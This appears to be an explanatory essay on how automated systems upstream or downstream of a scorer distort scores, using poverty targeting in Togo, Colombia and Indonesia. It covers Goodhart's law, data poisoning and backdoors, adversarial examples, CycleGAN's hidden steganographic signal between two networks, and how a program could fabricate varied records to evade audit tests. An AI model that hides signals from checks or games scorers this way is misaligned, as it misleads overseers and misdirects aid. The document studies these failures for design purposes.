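# Gaming Between Linked Automated Systems

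## Linked systems, proxies and Goodhart's law

Many organisations now make decisions by passing data through a pipeline, a chain of automated systems in which the output of one is the input of another. One system produces data, a model called the scorer turns the data into a score or a class, and a further system acts on the result, for example by granting a loan or sending a payment. Anything that produces or alters the scorer's inputs is upstream of it, and anything that acts on its output is downstream. Downstream actions may also change the next round of inputs. The weakness of this arrangement is that a system on either side of the scorer can change the score without changing what it is meant to measure. If that happens in enough cases, the overall figure improves without any improvement in what it is meant to measure.

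Poverty scoring is a good running example. A data source supplies observations about households, a scorer uses them to estimate how poor each household is, and an allocator spends aid according to the estimates. The problem arises if the allocator's funders judge it by the same scores, so that it counts as successful when fewer households are scored as "poor" the next year.

Most of this has existed in practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government of Togo extended Novissi, an emergency cash programme, to poor rural areas. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the programme selected recipients. One set of models used satellite images to estimate the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in the country, and these estimates were used to identify the 100 poorest cantons (Togo's smallest administrative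 unit). Another model estimated each mobile subscriber's daily consumption from phone records, and those with the lowest estimates received money through their phones. The researchers checked the results against a survey rather than treating the scores as the measure of success. No published case of an automated system gaming a poverty scorer has come to light, in Togo or elsewhere. The recorded gaming is by people, mostly households and local officials.

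### Why governments score poverty from signals

Rich countries can mostly look up what a household earns. In poorer countries, much work is informal and many families eat what they grow, so the state has no record of most people's income. Household surveys ask about living standards, but they typically reach only 0.001% to 0.01% of a country's people, according to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), a study of 34 countries that hold about three quarters of the world's extreme poor. Surveying everyone regularly would cost too much. If payments depended on the answers, people would also have a reason to misreport, especially about things nobody can check, such as how much they ate last week.

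So programmes use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the true outcome they care about. In this field, the true outcome is usually consumption, meaning what a household actually eats, uses and buys. Each observable input to the scorer, such as roof material or the number of calls in a week, is a signal. In the common method, the proxy means test, administrators run a small survey that records both consumption and easily checked facts, find the facts that together best predict consumption, and then collect only those facts from everybody.

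Even crude proxies save a lot of money. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that cutting extreme poverty to 1% in the 34 countries it studies, with transfers that rely on such proxies, would cost $211 billion a year. That is 19% of the cost of a universal basic income at the poverty line, but four times what the same reduction in the poverty gap (the total shortfall below the line) would cost if governments could see every household's living standard. Roughly $158 billion of the yearly cost is therefore due to governments being unable to observe consumption directly.

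Possessions are the traditional signal, and phone records are a newer one. In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) computed 797 indicators of phone behaviour for each person they studied in Afghanistan, including the share of conversations the person started and the number of different antennas the phone used. Researchers use satellite images for places that no surveyor has visited. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* explains that they train a model where they have both images and survey answers, then apply it where they have only images.

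These signals track poverty moderately well at best, and how well depends heavily on how poverty is defined. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, ran the same analysis in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation between the phone-based prediction and the surveyed value (1 would be perfect, 0 no relation) was between 0.20 and 0.59 for an index of household assets and between 0.09 and 0.54 for consumption. For income it was about zero. The team behind the Novissi score in rural Togo could not collect consumption data over the phone, so they trained the model on a proxy means test, itself only a proxy that captures about 48% of the variation in consumption.

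Officials who run a national programme read an aggregate metric rather than individual scores. This metric is a total or average of the scores, such as the share of households in the "poor" class.

### Gaming and improvement

Gaming means changing a score without a matching change in the true outcome. *Strategic Classification* (2015), which models the problem as a contest between the designer of a classifier and the people it classifies, uses the word only for methods that bring an unintended advantage "while not dishonest or against the rules". That definition is too narrow for linked automated systems, because a program can shift a score without pursuing any advantage. For example, if a phone company changes its tariffs and its customers start texting instead of calling, poverty scores based on phone use may shift across the whole country. Those scores would be wrong even though nobody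 meant to deceive anyone.

What separates gaming from real improvement is cause and effect. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a firm that screens programmers by their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond by contributing more have improved. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the same response is gaming. Before anyone reacts to the rule, the correlation between contributions and skill can look identical either way. Formally, for a scoring rule *f* and a true outcome *Y*, they define

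I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y before],

where E is the average over the population. The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. They also prove that designing rules which reliably encourage improvement is as hard as discovering the causal structure behind the data. In poverty terms, a metal roof does not feed anyone, but a sewing machine might, and a correlation table will not reveal which is which.

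A rule that uses only a non-causal signal can still encourage improvement if the easiest way to shift the signal is to improve the underlying quality it is meant to measure. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on the manipulation cost, which is the effort or expense of moving a signal away from its natural value.

In the poverty pipeline, households and aid allocators have opposing incentives. A household that wants aid has a reason to look poorer than it is. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a case in which people under-reported owning a flat-screen television by 16% in a follow-up survey after a census added a question about them. An allocator whose funders want to see poverty fall has a reason to make the same household look richer.

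### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Economists encountered this general problem well before machine learning. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when the paper first appeared, in 1975. A profile of him in Central Banking quotes the sentence that became Goodhart's law, which says that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

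*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, apparently by Goodhart himself, calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. It also makes a point that fits the allocator rather well: authorities that have set a target often want to show that they met it, so they may hold back from acting when they notice somebody manipulating the figure.

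Goodhart's law began as a throwaway line and does not specify a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They call the goal G, the metric that stands in for it M, and the party that uses M to guide its decisions the regulator.

Regressional Goodhart is the one type that nobody can avoid. If M equals G plus noise, picking cases with an extreme M also picks cases with extreme noise. In the Afghan survey, the asset index and consumption had a correlation of only 0.37. If the relation is linear, households two standard deviations below the mean on the index average only 0.74 standard deviations below the mean in consumption. A list of the thousand lowest-scoring households will therefore contain many that are less poor than they look, even if nobody games the index.

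How much harm comes from selecting on a metric depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the gap between metric and goal follows a normal distribution, only a very weak form of the law appears. When the gap follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than equally extreme values of the goal, the correlation between metric and goal turns negative among the top values of the metric. A clerk's slip that adds two zeros to a family's livestock count is an example of this thick-tailed kind of error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls the law weak if the expected value of the goal levels off below its maximum as selection on the metric tightens, and strong if it falls to its minimum.

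Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a metric into a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Suppose that ordinary subscribers who make fewer calls tend to consume less. An allocator that pays the subscribers with the fewest calls will reach some destitute people, but also many owners of spare SIM cards who make their calls on another phone. Relations can also decay with age, without any selection pressure. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues found that precision dropped by 10–14% when the model or the phone data were about 18 months old. An official who sees only the scores would struggle to tell this ageing from extremal Goodhart.

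In causal Goodhart, the regulator intervenes on the system instead of only selecting from it. For example, households with metal roofs tend to consume more, so a ministry subsidises metal roofs. The subsidy raises households' scores without raising their consumption. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that even a regulator who understands the causal structure perfectly will break the correlation by intervening.

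In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own goals causes the collapse. Björkegren and colleagues cite a case from Colombia, documented by Camacho and Conover. After local officials learned the rule that decided eligibility for a social programme, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. Manheim and Garrabrant use the name "cobra effects" for cases in which the regulator itself created the incentive, as an allocator does when its funding depends on its scores. The name comes from a possibly invented story about a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them.

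### Failures between several agents

A pipeline may contain several systems that each optimise something, often with no knowledge of one another. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the analysis to this setting. It defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as a case where the actions of one or more other agents cause an agent that can do well in some circumstances to behave in ways that harm its own outcome. The harm is to the agent's goal, and its metric may look good throughout. For example, an allocator whose goal is to feed families has failed in this sense if it scores well while families go hungry.

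The definition does not require malice, though it does not exclude it. This matters for chains of software, where it would be odd to look for a culprit. One of Manheim's examples is a pair of simple pricing programs on Amazon whose interaction raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

He lists five modes:

- Accidental steering: several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and so set off one of the failures that a single optimiser can suffer.
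- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals clash anyway, for instance by bidding against each other for the same resource.
- Adversarial optimisation: an opponent exploits the gaps in another agent's model by selecting the cases on which that model performs badly.
- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent puts false evidence into another agent's data, or hides part of the true evidence.
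- Goal co-option: an opponent controls the machinery that another agent runs on or relies on, and uses it to alter that agent's objective, labels or output.

Input spoofing and filtering is the clearest form of gaming in a linked system. An upstream system alters or withholds signals, which changes the score but not consumption. Adversarial optimisation is also gaming when the model under attack is the scorer. For example, an allocator might identify the households that the scorer overrates and enrol only those.

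Accidental steering is gaming whenever the unplanned push changes the scores. For example, a charity that gives away roofs and a company that gives away airtime could together lift thousands of households over the cut-off without knowing about each other. If the push harms something other than a score, as in Manheim's example of fishing fleets that jointly collapse a fish stock, it is a different problem.

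Coordination failure is not gaming. Two aid agencies that spend half their budgets competing for the same villages waste money, but this does not make the scores wrong. Goal co-option is harder to classify. A program that overwrites the scores in a database technically meets the definition of gaming, because it changes only the scores. But this is better called tampering, because it works through access to the scorer rather than through the signals. The remedy is also different: tampering calls for restricting access to the database, while the other cases call for a better scoring rule or an independent check.

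Manheim leaves one related pattern off his list because it may involve optimisation or several agents only indirectly. A model predicts more crime in a district, the police send more officers there, the officers find more crime, and their reports go back into the model as confirmation. A similar loop forms in a poverty pipeline if the allocator's spending changes the signals used for next year's scores. That loop amounts to gaming whenever the scores change without a change in consumption.

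## How an upstream system changes what the scorer reads

A poverty scorer uses only the signals it receives, so anyone who produces or handles those signals, from the household to the program that cleans the data, can change the score. The simplest way is to change real behaviour, for example by sending more texts or selling the television before the surveyor visits. How much people change their behaviour depends on how much weight the scorer gives a signal and how hard the signal is to change.

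### The best response to a linear score

The simplest scorer is linear. Its score is a + b′x, where a is a constant, x is the list of signals, b is the list of weights, and b′x is the sum of each signal times its weight. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), a revision of their 2020 paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight model a person who faces such a rule, gains from a higher score and loses from every departure from natural behaviour. They assume that the loss is quadratic, so moving a signal twice as far quadruples the loss.

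With a single signal, a shift of s adds bs to the score and costs ½cs², where c is the manipulation cost. The cost of each further small step, cs per unit, starts near zero and grows with the shift, while the benefit stays at b per unit. The best shift is b/c, where the two are equal.

With several signals, the costs form a matrix C. Its diagonal entries show how hard each signal is to move alone, and the other entries show how moving one signal changes the cost of moving another. The person picks the new signals x* that maximise

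a + b′x* − ½(x* − x)′C(x* − x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = C(x* − x), and therefore

x* = x + C⁻¹b.

Suppose the first signal has weight 2 and cost 1, the second has weight 1 and cost 10, and changing one does not affect the cost of changing the other. The person moves the first signal by 2, which adds 4 to the score, and the second by 0.1, which adds 0.1. Almost all of the 4.1-point distortion comes from the lower-cost signal. The total cost to the person is 2.05, half of what the higher score is worth. If a scorer gives richer households higher scores and a household wants to look poor, it moves each signal by the same amount in the opposite direction.

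Each signal adds b²/c to the score, so doubling a signal's weight quadruples its distortion. Designers normally choose weights from data collected before anyone had a reason to react, and they give the most weight to the signal that predicted best. If that signal is also easy to move, the scorer is most vulnerable to gaming where it relies most on the data.

Gaming raises the score more when moving the first signal makes the second easier to move. If the two off-diagonal entries of C are −1 instead of 0 to reflect this link, the shifts grow to 2.33 and 0.33 and the score rises by 5 points instead of 4.1.

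Björkegren and his co-authors measured how hard it is for people to change different kinds of phone behaviour. In Nairobi, 1,557 smartphone owners installed an app that recorded their phone use. In some weeks the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one kind of behaviour, such as a fixed sum for every incoming call. Payment had 49 times as strong an effect on the number of texts sent as on the number of people called during working hours. There was also a hint that paying for one behaviour could change another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, possibly to ask their contacts to ring them.

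The estimated cost, in US cents per squared action, was 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. With a reward of one cent per action, the response formula implies about 33 extra texts a week, two extra calls made and fewer than one extra call received. The extra texts would be real, but they would carry no information about the sender's income because they were sent for a reward.

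Many programmes pay everyone on one side of a cut-off instead of paying by the point, which changes the response. The least costly way to move the score by d points uses the same mix of signals as before and, in the example with separate costs, costs d²/8.2. If aid is worth 2 units, everyone on the ineligible side within about 4 points of the cut-off will move just across it, and nobody further away will move. Cases therefore cluster just on the eligible side of the cut-off, leaving a gap on the other side. Auditors can look for this pattern without knowing anyone's true consumption.

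### Level and ranking

If everybody has the same manipulation costs, everybody's signals shift by the same amount, and every score in the example rises by 4.1 points. The ranking stays the same, so a programme that pays the lowest-scoring fifth of households still picks the same households. But a programme that pays everyone below a fixed line picks a different set, and any official figure for the share of households in poverty is wrong.

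A designer who knows the size of the shift can easily correct for it by changing only the constant a. But people still put effort into manipulating, as Björkegren and colleagues point out, and in this case they get nothing for it.

The usual accuracy checks can miss the problem. Researchers often judge a phone-based score by its correlation with surveyed consumption, and adding 4.1 points to every score does not change that correlation.

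Unequal costs are more harmful. Suppose a single signal has weight 2 and two households have natural scores of 10 and 12. The first household has a cost of 1, so it gains 4 points and ends at 14. The second has a cost of 4, so it gains 1 point and ends at 13. Their order is now reversed, and changing the constant cannot restore it. The score now reflects both how well off a household is and how easily it can move its signals.

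In Nairobi, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to move a signal as someone at the 10th, and by the response formula would move it twice as far for the same reward. Participants who described themselves as good with technology had only a 9% advantage, so a designer could not have predicted most of the difference from that self-description. The behaviours that were easiest to move on average also varied most between people once the app paid for them. Signals that are easy to move therefore tend to distort both the average level the scorer reads and the ranking of people.

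As an exception, manipulation carries useful information when the people who can move a signal most easily are the ones the programme wants to reach. The estimator that Björkegren and colleagues designed to anticipate manipulation gives such a signal more weight. A designer would need to know that this condition holds, but I expect that in most programmes nobody has checked.

### False, missing and poisoned data

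A system that sits between the household and the scorer has easier options than changing real behaviour. Manheim describes three versions of input spoofing and filtering, which differ in what the upstream party can access.

In the first method, the upstream party fabricates events that another agent learns from. Examples include fake reviews in a rating system and market orders that traders post and then quickly cancel. The method also works on a scorer that has finished training. A program that fills in household records could enter an earth floor where there is a tiled one, and the score would fall as if the family had torn out the tiles. The program must be able to submit a record that the scorer's operators accept as genuine, but it does not need the exact weights, since it is usually obvious which answers suggest poverty. The manipulation cost is then the risk of being caught, which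 may be far lower than the price of a floor.

Poisoning the training data requires different access and affects more households. Suppose a training survey contains 100 households with metal roofs, which consume $3 a day on average, while households with other roofs average $2. A simple scorer trained on this survey adds $1 a day to its estimate for a metal roof. If somebody adds 25 invented metal-roofed households that consume $8 a day, the average for metal roofs rises to $4 and the scorer adds $2 instead. Its estimate for every real household with a metal roof is now $1 a day higher, although nobody has changed that household's record. The attacker needs access only to the survey, and the error lasts until someone retrains the scorer on clean data. Manheim also points to work on backdoors, in which poisoned examples leave a model working normally except on inputs that carry a particular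 mark.

His second version concerns active learning, where a model's estimates determine which data its operators collect next. An upstream party can craft a source that looks unusually informative so that the operators collect data from it. In a poverty pipeline, the program might send surveyors to the villages where its predictions are least certain. A supplier who knew this could prepare a few villages and make the predictions for them uncertain. This takes more knowledge than ordinary poisoning because the supplier has to predict what the program will select.

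In the third version, the upstream party hides true evidence. Suppose a data supplier holds records for 1,000 households, 400 of them poor, and drops the records of 200 poor households as incomplete. The share of poor households in the data falls from 40% to 25%. Every remaining record is true, so checking records one by one won't reveal the omission. The supplier only needs to be able to withhold records, and Manheim notes that filtering can have effects similar to spoofing in systems where nobody can insert false data.

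Filtering is also easy to do by accident. A cleaning program that discards phones with very few calls as inactive may remove many of the poorest subscribers. Measured poverty would then fall, and this would still count as gaming.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, carefully chosen change that makes a model give the wrong output. The change can be too small for a person to notice. A linear score is enough to show how such a small change can cause the error.

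A scorer might weight each pixel in a million-pixel satellite image by either +0.001 or −0.001. Changing one pixel's brightness by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the score by a hundred-thousandth of a point. Changing every pixel by that amount, each in the direction that raises the score, adds 10 points. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. The chosen pattern moves the score a thousand times as far as noise does, though the two look much the same.

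The same response formula applies here, but with a very large number of signals that are each very easy to change. A program that processes images can easily change every pixel, while a household has only a few dozen possessions and must pay for each change.

Most image models are not linear, but someone with full access to a model can calculate how its output responds to each pixel, adjust the image a little, and repeat. Without that access, an attacker can submit many inputs and watch the scores, or build a copy of the model and attack the copy. Manheim cites techniques for "stealing" a model in this way. In every case, the attacker must control the image closely enough for the pattern to reach the scorer intact.

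### A hidden signal between two networks

An experiment from 2017 shows that training alone, with no attacker, can produce something similar. CycleGAN translates one kind of image into another. It uses two neural networks that are trained together. One turns an aerial photograph into a map, and the other turns the map back into a photograph. Part of the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, measures how much the returned photograph differs from the original. Further networks check that the outputs look like real maps and photographs. The designers hoped that an accurate round trip would mean the map had captured what was in the photograph.

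In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. It converted photographs to maps and back suspiciously well. One photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstructed photograph. An ordinary map could not have carried that information, since a huge number of photographs could match the same map.

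The dots survived because the first network had encoded them in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern that people could not see, and the second network used that pattern to rebuild the photograph. Hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary is called steganography, hence the paper's title. Adding random noise of about 1% of the brightness range to the map disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which affects the visible map more than the fine pattern, did little harm.

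Chu and colleagues then chose a target photograph and looked for maps that would make the second network produce it. Starting from virtually any map, they could find a near-identical one that worked. The change they needed became smaller as training went on, so training had made the second network steadily more sensitive to faint patterns. They describe the second network as cooperating in an attack on itself. This requires only that both networks adjust to reduce the same loss.

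The loss was the score here, and the true outcome was a meaningful translation. The score improved partly for reasons unrelated to meaning. Researchers later used this effect deliberately. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a scheme that uses CycleGAN's reversibility to conceal images.

How much this matters for a poverty pipeline depends on how its models are trained. A hidden code needs a second model that has learned to decode it, and a scorer that an agency trains separately has not. If a developer trains the image-processing model and the scorer together, the CycleGAN result applies fairly directly. If the developer trains the image-processing model against a fixed scorer, the two can't develop a shared code, but training can still find patterns that happen to move the score, in effect producing adversarial examples unintentionally.

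### Measured manipulation in Colombia and Indonesia

Colombian officials manipulated SISBEN, a census of the poor that the government introduced in the 1990s. It gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on answers to about 24 questions on utilities, housing, education and the members of the household. Urban families scoring 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers.

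Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records of about 18 million people in urban areas. In the early years they found bursts of interviews before mayoral elections. Many residents thought an interview was enough to qualify, so politicians could hand out interviews as favours. Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the distribution of scores dropped sharply exactly at the cutoff of 47, with too many families just below it and too few just above, and the drop grew over the following years.

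A recession in 1999 would not have produced a sharp drop at one particular score, though it might have pushed more families below the line. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie, and found no drop at 47. The drop in the census was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only in the six months before an election.

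The records partly show how people manipulated the scores. Most of the recorded scores matched those recalculated from the recorded answers, so most of the manipulation was done by falsifying the answers, not by overwriting the final score. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods had interviews dated the same day and a score of 31. Their recorded schooling, earnings and possessions were identical, as were the names of the supervisor, the coordinator and the data-entry clerk. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below the cut-off.

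Camacho and Conover's "back of the envelope" estimate is that about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of roughly 40 million. The 7% of the health and social security budget mentioned earlier comes from the same estimate. This money was not necessarily all wasted because, as they acknowledge, the manipulation may have corrected a poor formula if the families who benefited were truly in need.

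The original study attributes the manipulation mainly to local officials, and its sample leaves out the richer neighbourhoods, so a graph of its scores does not describe the whole population. Wadia, Dandi and Jordan (2024) exaggerate the case in *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning*, where they write that people learned to manipulate their scores until the threshold qualified almost the whole population.

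An experiment in Indonesia provides a cleaner test of what households do. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, worked with the government to vary the questions in its 2015 targeting census, which covered 25 million households. The census asked about flat-screen televisions in randomly chosen provinces and about the number of rooms in the others. A second random assignment determined whether it asked about SIM cards or toilets. The government kept the scoring formula secret, so households could not know that it ended up using none of the new questions.

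About six months later, a separate national survey asked everyone about all four items. In the provinces where the census had asked about televisions, reported ownership was 1.7 percentage points lower, which is the 16% fall already cited. To check whether people were really buying fewer televisions, the researchers obtained sales figures covering 85–90% of the market from a market research firm. Sales would have had to drop by 62% for ownership to fall by 16% within six months. They did not drop detectably, and the researchers calculate that at least 94% of the fall was a change in what people reported. A year later, the difference in reported ownership had disappeared.

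The other three questions had no detectable effect. Banerjee and colleagues speculate that televisions were both easy to hide and an obvious sign of wealth. Rooms are harder to hide because a surveyor can count them while walking through the house. When the researchers added the new items to the government's model, denying a television raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items.

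The false answers appeared in the national survey, which had no role in deciding who received aid. The targeting agencies could not even see identifiable data from it, but Indonesia uses it to calculate poverty rates. Misreporting aimed at the scorer had therefore spread into the kind of data an agency would use to check the scorer, which is the most worrying detail for anyone who designs a pipeline.

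The two cases fit the response formula reasonably well. Colombian officials knew the weights and could change an answer by typing, while Indonesian households had to guess the weights and responded only slightly and briefly. The two countries ran different programmes, so the comparison can't show how much of the contrast comes from secrecy. The Colombian government evidently thought secrecy mattered, because it introduced a new formula in 2003 and kept that one secret.

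### What automation would change

A program in the position of the Colombian clerks would need much less effort to manipulate the data, since changing one database field takes it almost none. When the cost term in the response formula is near zero, the predicted shift is very large, though detection and technical limits would still restrain the program.

The two sides may adapt at different rates. The Colombian drop built up over several years, and the government replaced the formula in 2003. A program could exploit a newly discovered weakness as soon as it processes the next batch of records, while the agency might retrain its scorer once a year. Manheim notes that speed differences between agents make exploitation worse because older and slower systems remain exposed as new methods appear.

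Scale would mostly affect detection. The 45,000 records from a single day stood out because someone had copied the same answers over and over. Copying saves labour, which doesn't matter when a program fills in the answers. Camacho and Conover calculate that the SISBEN questionnaire allowed about 16 billion combinations of answers, around 600 million of which gave a score of 50. A program could give every family a different and plausible set of answers and spread the scores smoothly below 47 instead of clustering them next to it, so neither of the tests that exposed the Colombian officials would work well.

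An outsider can learn a secret scoring formula by running trials. Björkegren and colleagues recount a press report about a fraudster who studied a digital lender for several months, used 30 SIM cards to generate data, worked out how the lender approved loans, and took $30,000 in one day. Researchers in Afghanistan computed 797 phone indicators. A linear score using that many signals has 798 unknown numbers, one weight per signal plus a constant, so 798 well-chosen trials reveal it completely if each returns an exact score. Running that many trials would be laborious with 30 SIM cards but easy for a program that can submit records and read the results.

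Many trials can also produce gaming even if no one tries to learn the formula. Suppose an engineer automates the choice of settings for a data-cleaning program and keeps whichever version gives the best poverty figure. If the settings affect that figure only through random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 10 versions will beat the average by about 1.5 points, and the best of 1,000 by about 3.2. The households have not changed, but the engineer may believe that the cleaning has improved.

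Automation could also make the distortion more uniform. People differ in how easily they can game a score, so their manipulation changes the ranking, and neighbours notice when a comfortable family receives aid ahead of a hungry one. A single program that handles every record can move all the scores by the same amount. The poorest households would still top the list, so an official who checked only the order would find nothing wrong.

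## How a downstream system changes the signal by acting on the score

A system that acts on a score can change the data behind the next score. An allocator uses this year's poverty scores to send money to the lowest-scoring villages. The money changes life there, next year's signals reflect some of the change, and the agency retrains its scorer on the new data. This cycle occurs only if someone acts on the score or hears about it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on the cycle, is therefore slightly too broad in holding that it occurs whenever a model's predictions concern people.

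### What the action changes

The downstream system's action may change the true outcome. If the money raises consumption, next year's lower poverty figure is correct and nobody has gamed anything. The action can also make the outcome worse. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that judges an applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the applicant then defaults, the prediction helped to cause it, but the record of the default is accurate.

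Sometimes the action changes a signal without changing what it is meant to measure. Suppose an allocator requires recipients to confirm every payment by phone. They use their phones more, so a phone-based scorer rates them as better off even if they consume no more. This is gaming, though the requirement may have been meant only to prevent fraud.

The action can also change which cases anybody observes, so the data as a whole can mislead even when every record is accurate. If surveyors visit only the villages that receive aid, the agency never learns that it missed a poor one. Employers likewise see how well someone does the job only if they hire that person.

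When aid works, it is hard to check the score that directed it. A village scored as poor receives money and is no longer poor a year later, so the original score looks like a mistake. Traffic forecasts are self-negating in the same way, since a prediction of an empty road attracts drivers. By contrast, a video site's predictions tend to be self-fulfilling, because the site promotes the videos it expects people to watch.

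### Stable and optimal models

Economists argued about this long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the argument to Oskar Morgenstern, who held in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. If you plot the outcome against the forecast, the curve must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, so the forecast at that point comes true.

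Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning under the name performative prediction. Write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed, but here the choice of θ affects both the predictions and the cases. That leads to two different ideas of a good model:

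- A stable model θ_S has the lowest average loss on data drawn from D(θ_S), the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- An optimal model θ_O has the lowest average loss when each candidate θ is judged on its own data, D(θ).

They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For one kind of toss, the forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + θ and the actual chance is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the influence of the forecast. A second kind of toss is the mirror image. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

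When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model correctly forecasts a 75% chance of heads. The optimal model forecasts 83% when the chance is only 77%, but its average loss is lower (0.183 versus 0.188). Its exaggerated forecast raises the chance of heads, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A poverty scorer could in principle reduce its error the same way, if its scores led an allocator to make households more predictable.

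### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its best model, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the settings change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks steadily when that factor is below 1. If any one of the theorem's assumptions fails, there are cases in which retraining never settles.

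A simulation of the loop used 18,357 records from a public credit dataset. The simulated applicants could shift three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, without changing their chance of default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to shift, but failed to settle when they were easy to shift. Easy manipulation can therefore keep the scorer changing indefinitely, as well as distorting a single round of scores. The records were real but the applicants' reactions were assumed, so the simulation checks the theory and gives little evidence of how borrowers behave.

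A single number is enough to see the mechanism. Suppose each new estimate is 1 + e times the last one, where 1 is the estimate without feedback and e is the strength of the loop. Perdomo and colleagues use this case in a proof. With squared error, γ equals β, so the condition reduces to ε < 1. Starting from 0, the estimates run as follows:

| Round | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 | e = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
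| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 | 1.59 |

With e = 0.5, the estimate settles at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and its distance from 2 halves every round. With e = 1.2, the estimate grows without limit. It would stay at −5 if it started there, but from any other starting point it moves away from −5. With e = −1.2, the loop is self-negating, and the estimate swings more widely each round.

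Hard cut-offs can also cause endless swings. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the estimate is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. No estimate is stable, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In the same way, a village scored as poor gets aid and is no longer poor, so the next year it gets no aid and becomes poor again.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) reports better convergence, in theory and in experiments, when retraining includes data from earlier deployments. The one-number loop suggests why this helps and when it isn't enough. If each estimate uses the average of the last two rounds instead of just the last round, the swings at e = −1.2 die out and the estimate settles near 0.45. At e = 1.2, the estimate still diverges, but more slowly.

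The pace of retraining also matters. Wadia and colleagues describe a study in which people adapt gradually to a classifier, and its designer can update it faster or slower than they adapt. The two choices led to different equilibria, and in some settings both sides were better off when the designer updated faster. This complicates the usual advice to commit to a rule that anticipates people's reactions.

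### Stable but wrong

When the estimate settles at 2, the agency's data match its model, so retraining changes nothing. If the allocator's actions raised consumption, 2 may be accurate. But if they raised only the measurement that the agency trains on, consumption is still 1, and the scorer will report double the true figure for as long as the programme lasts.

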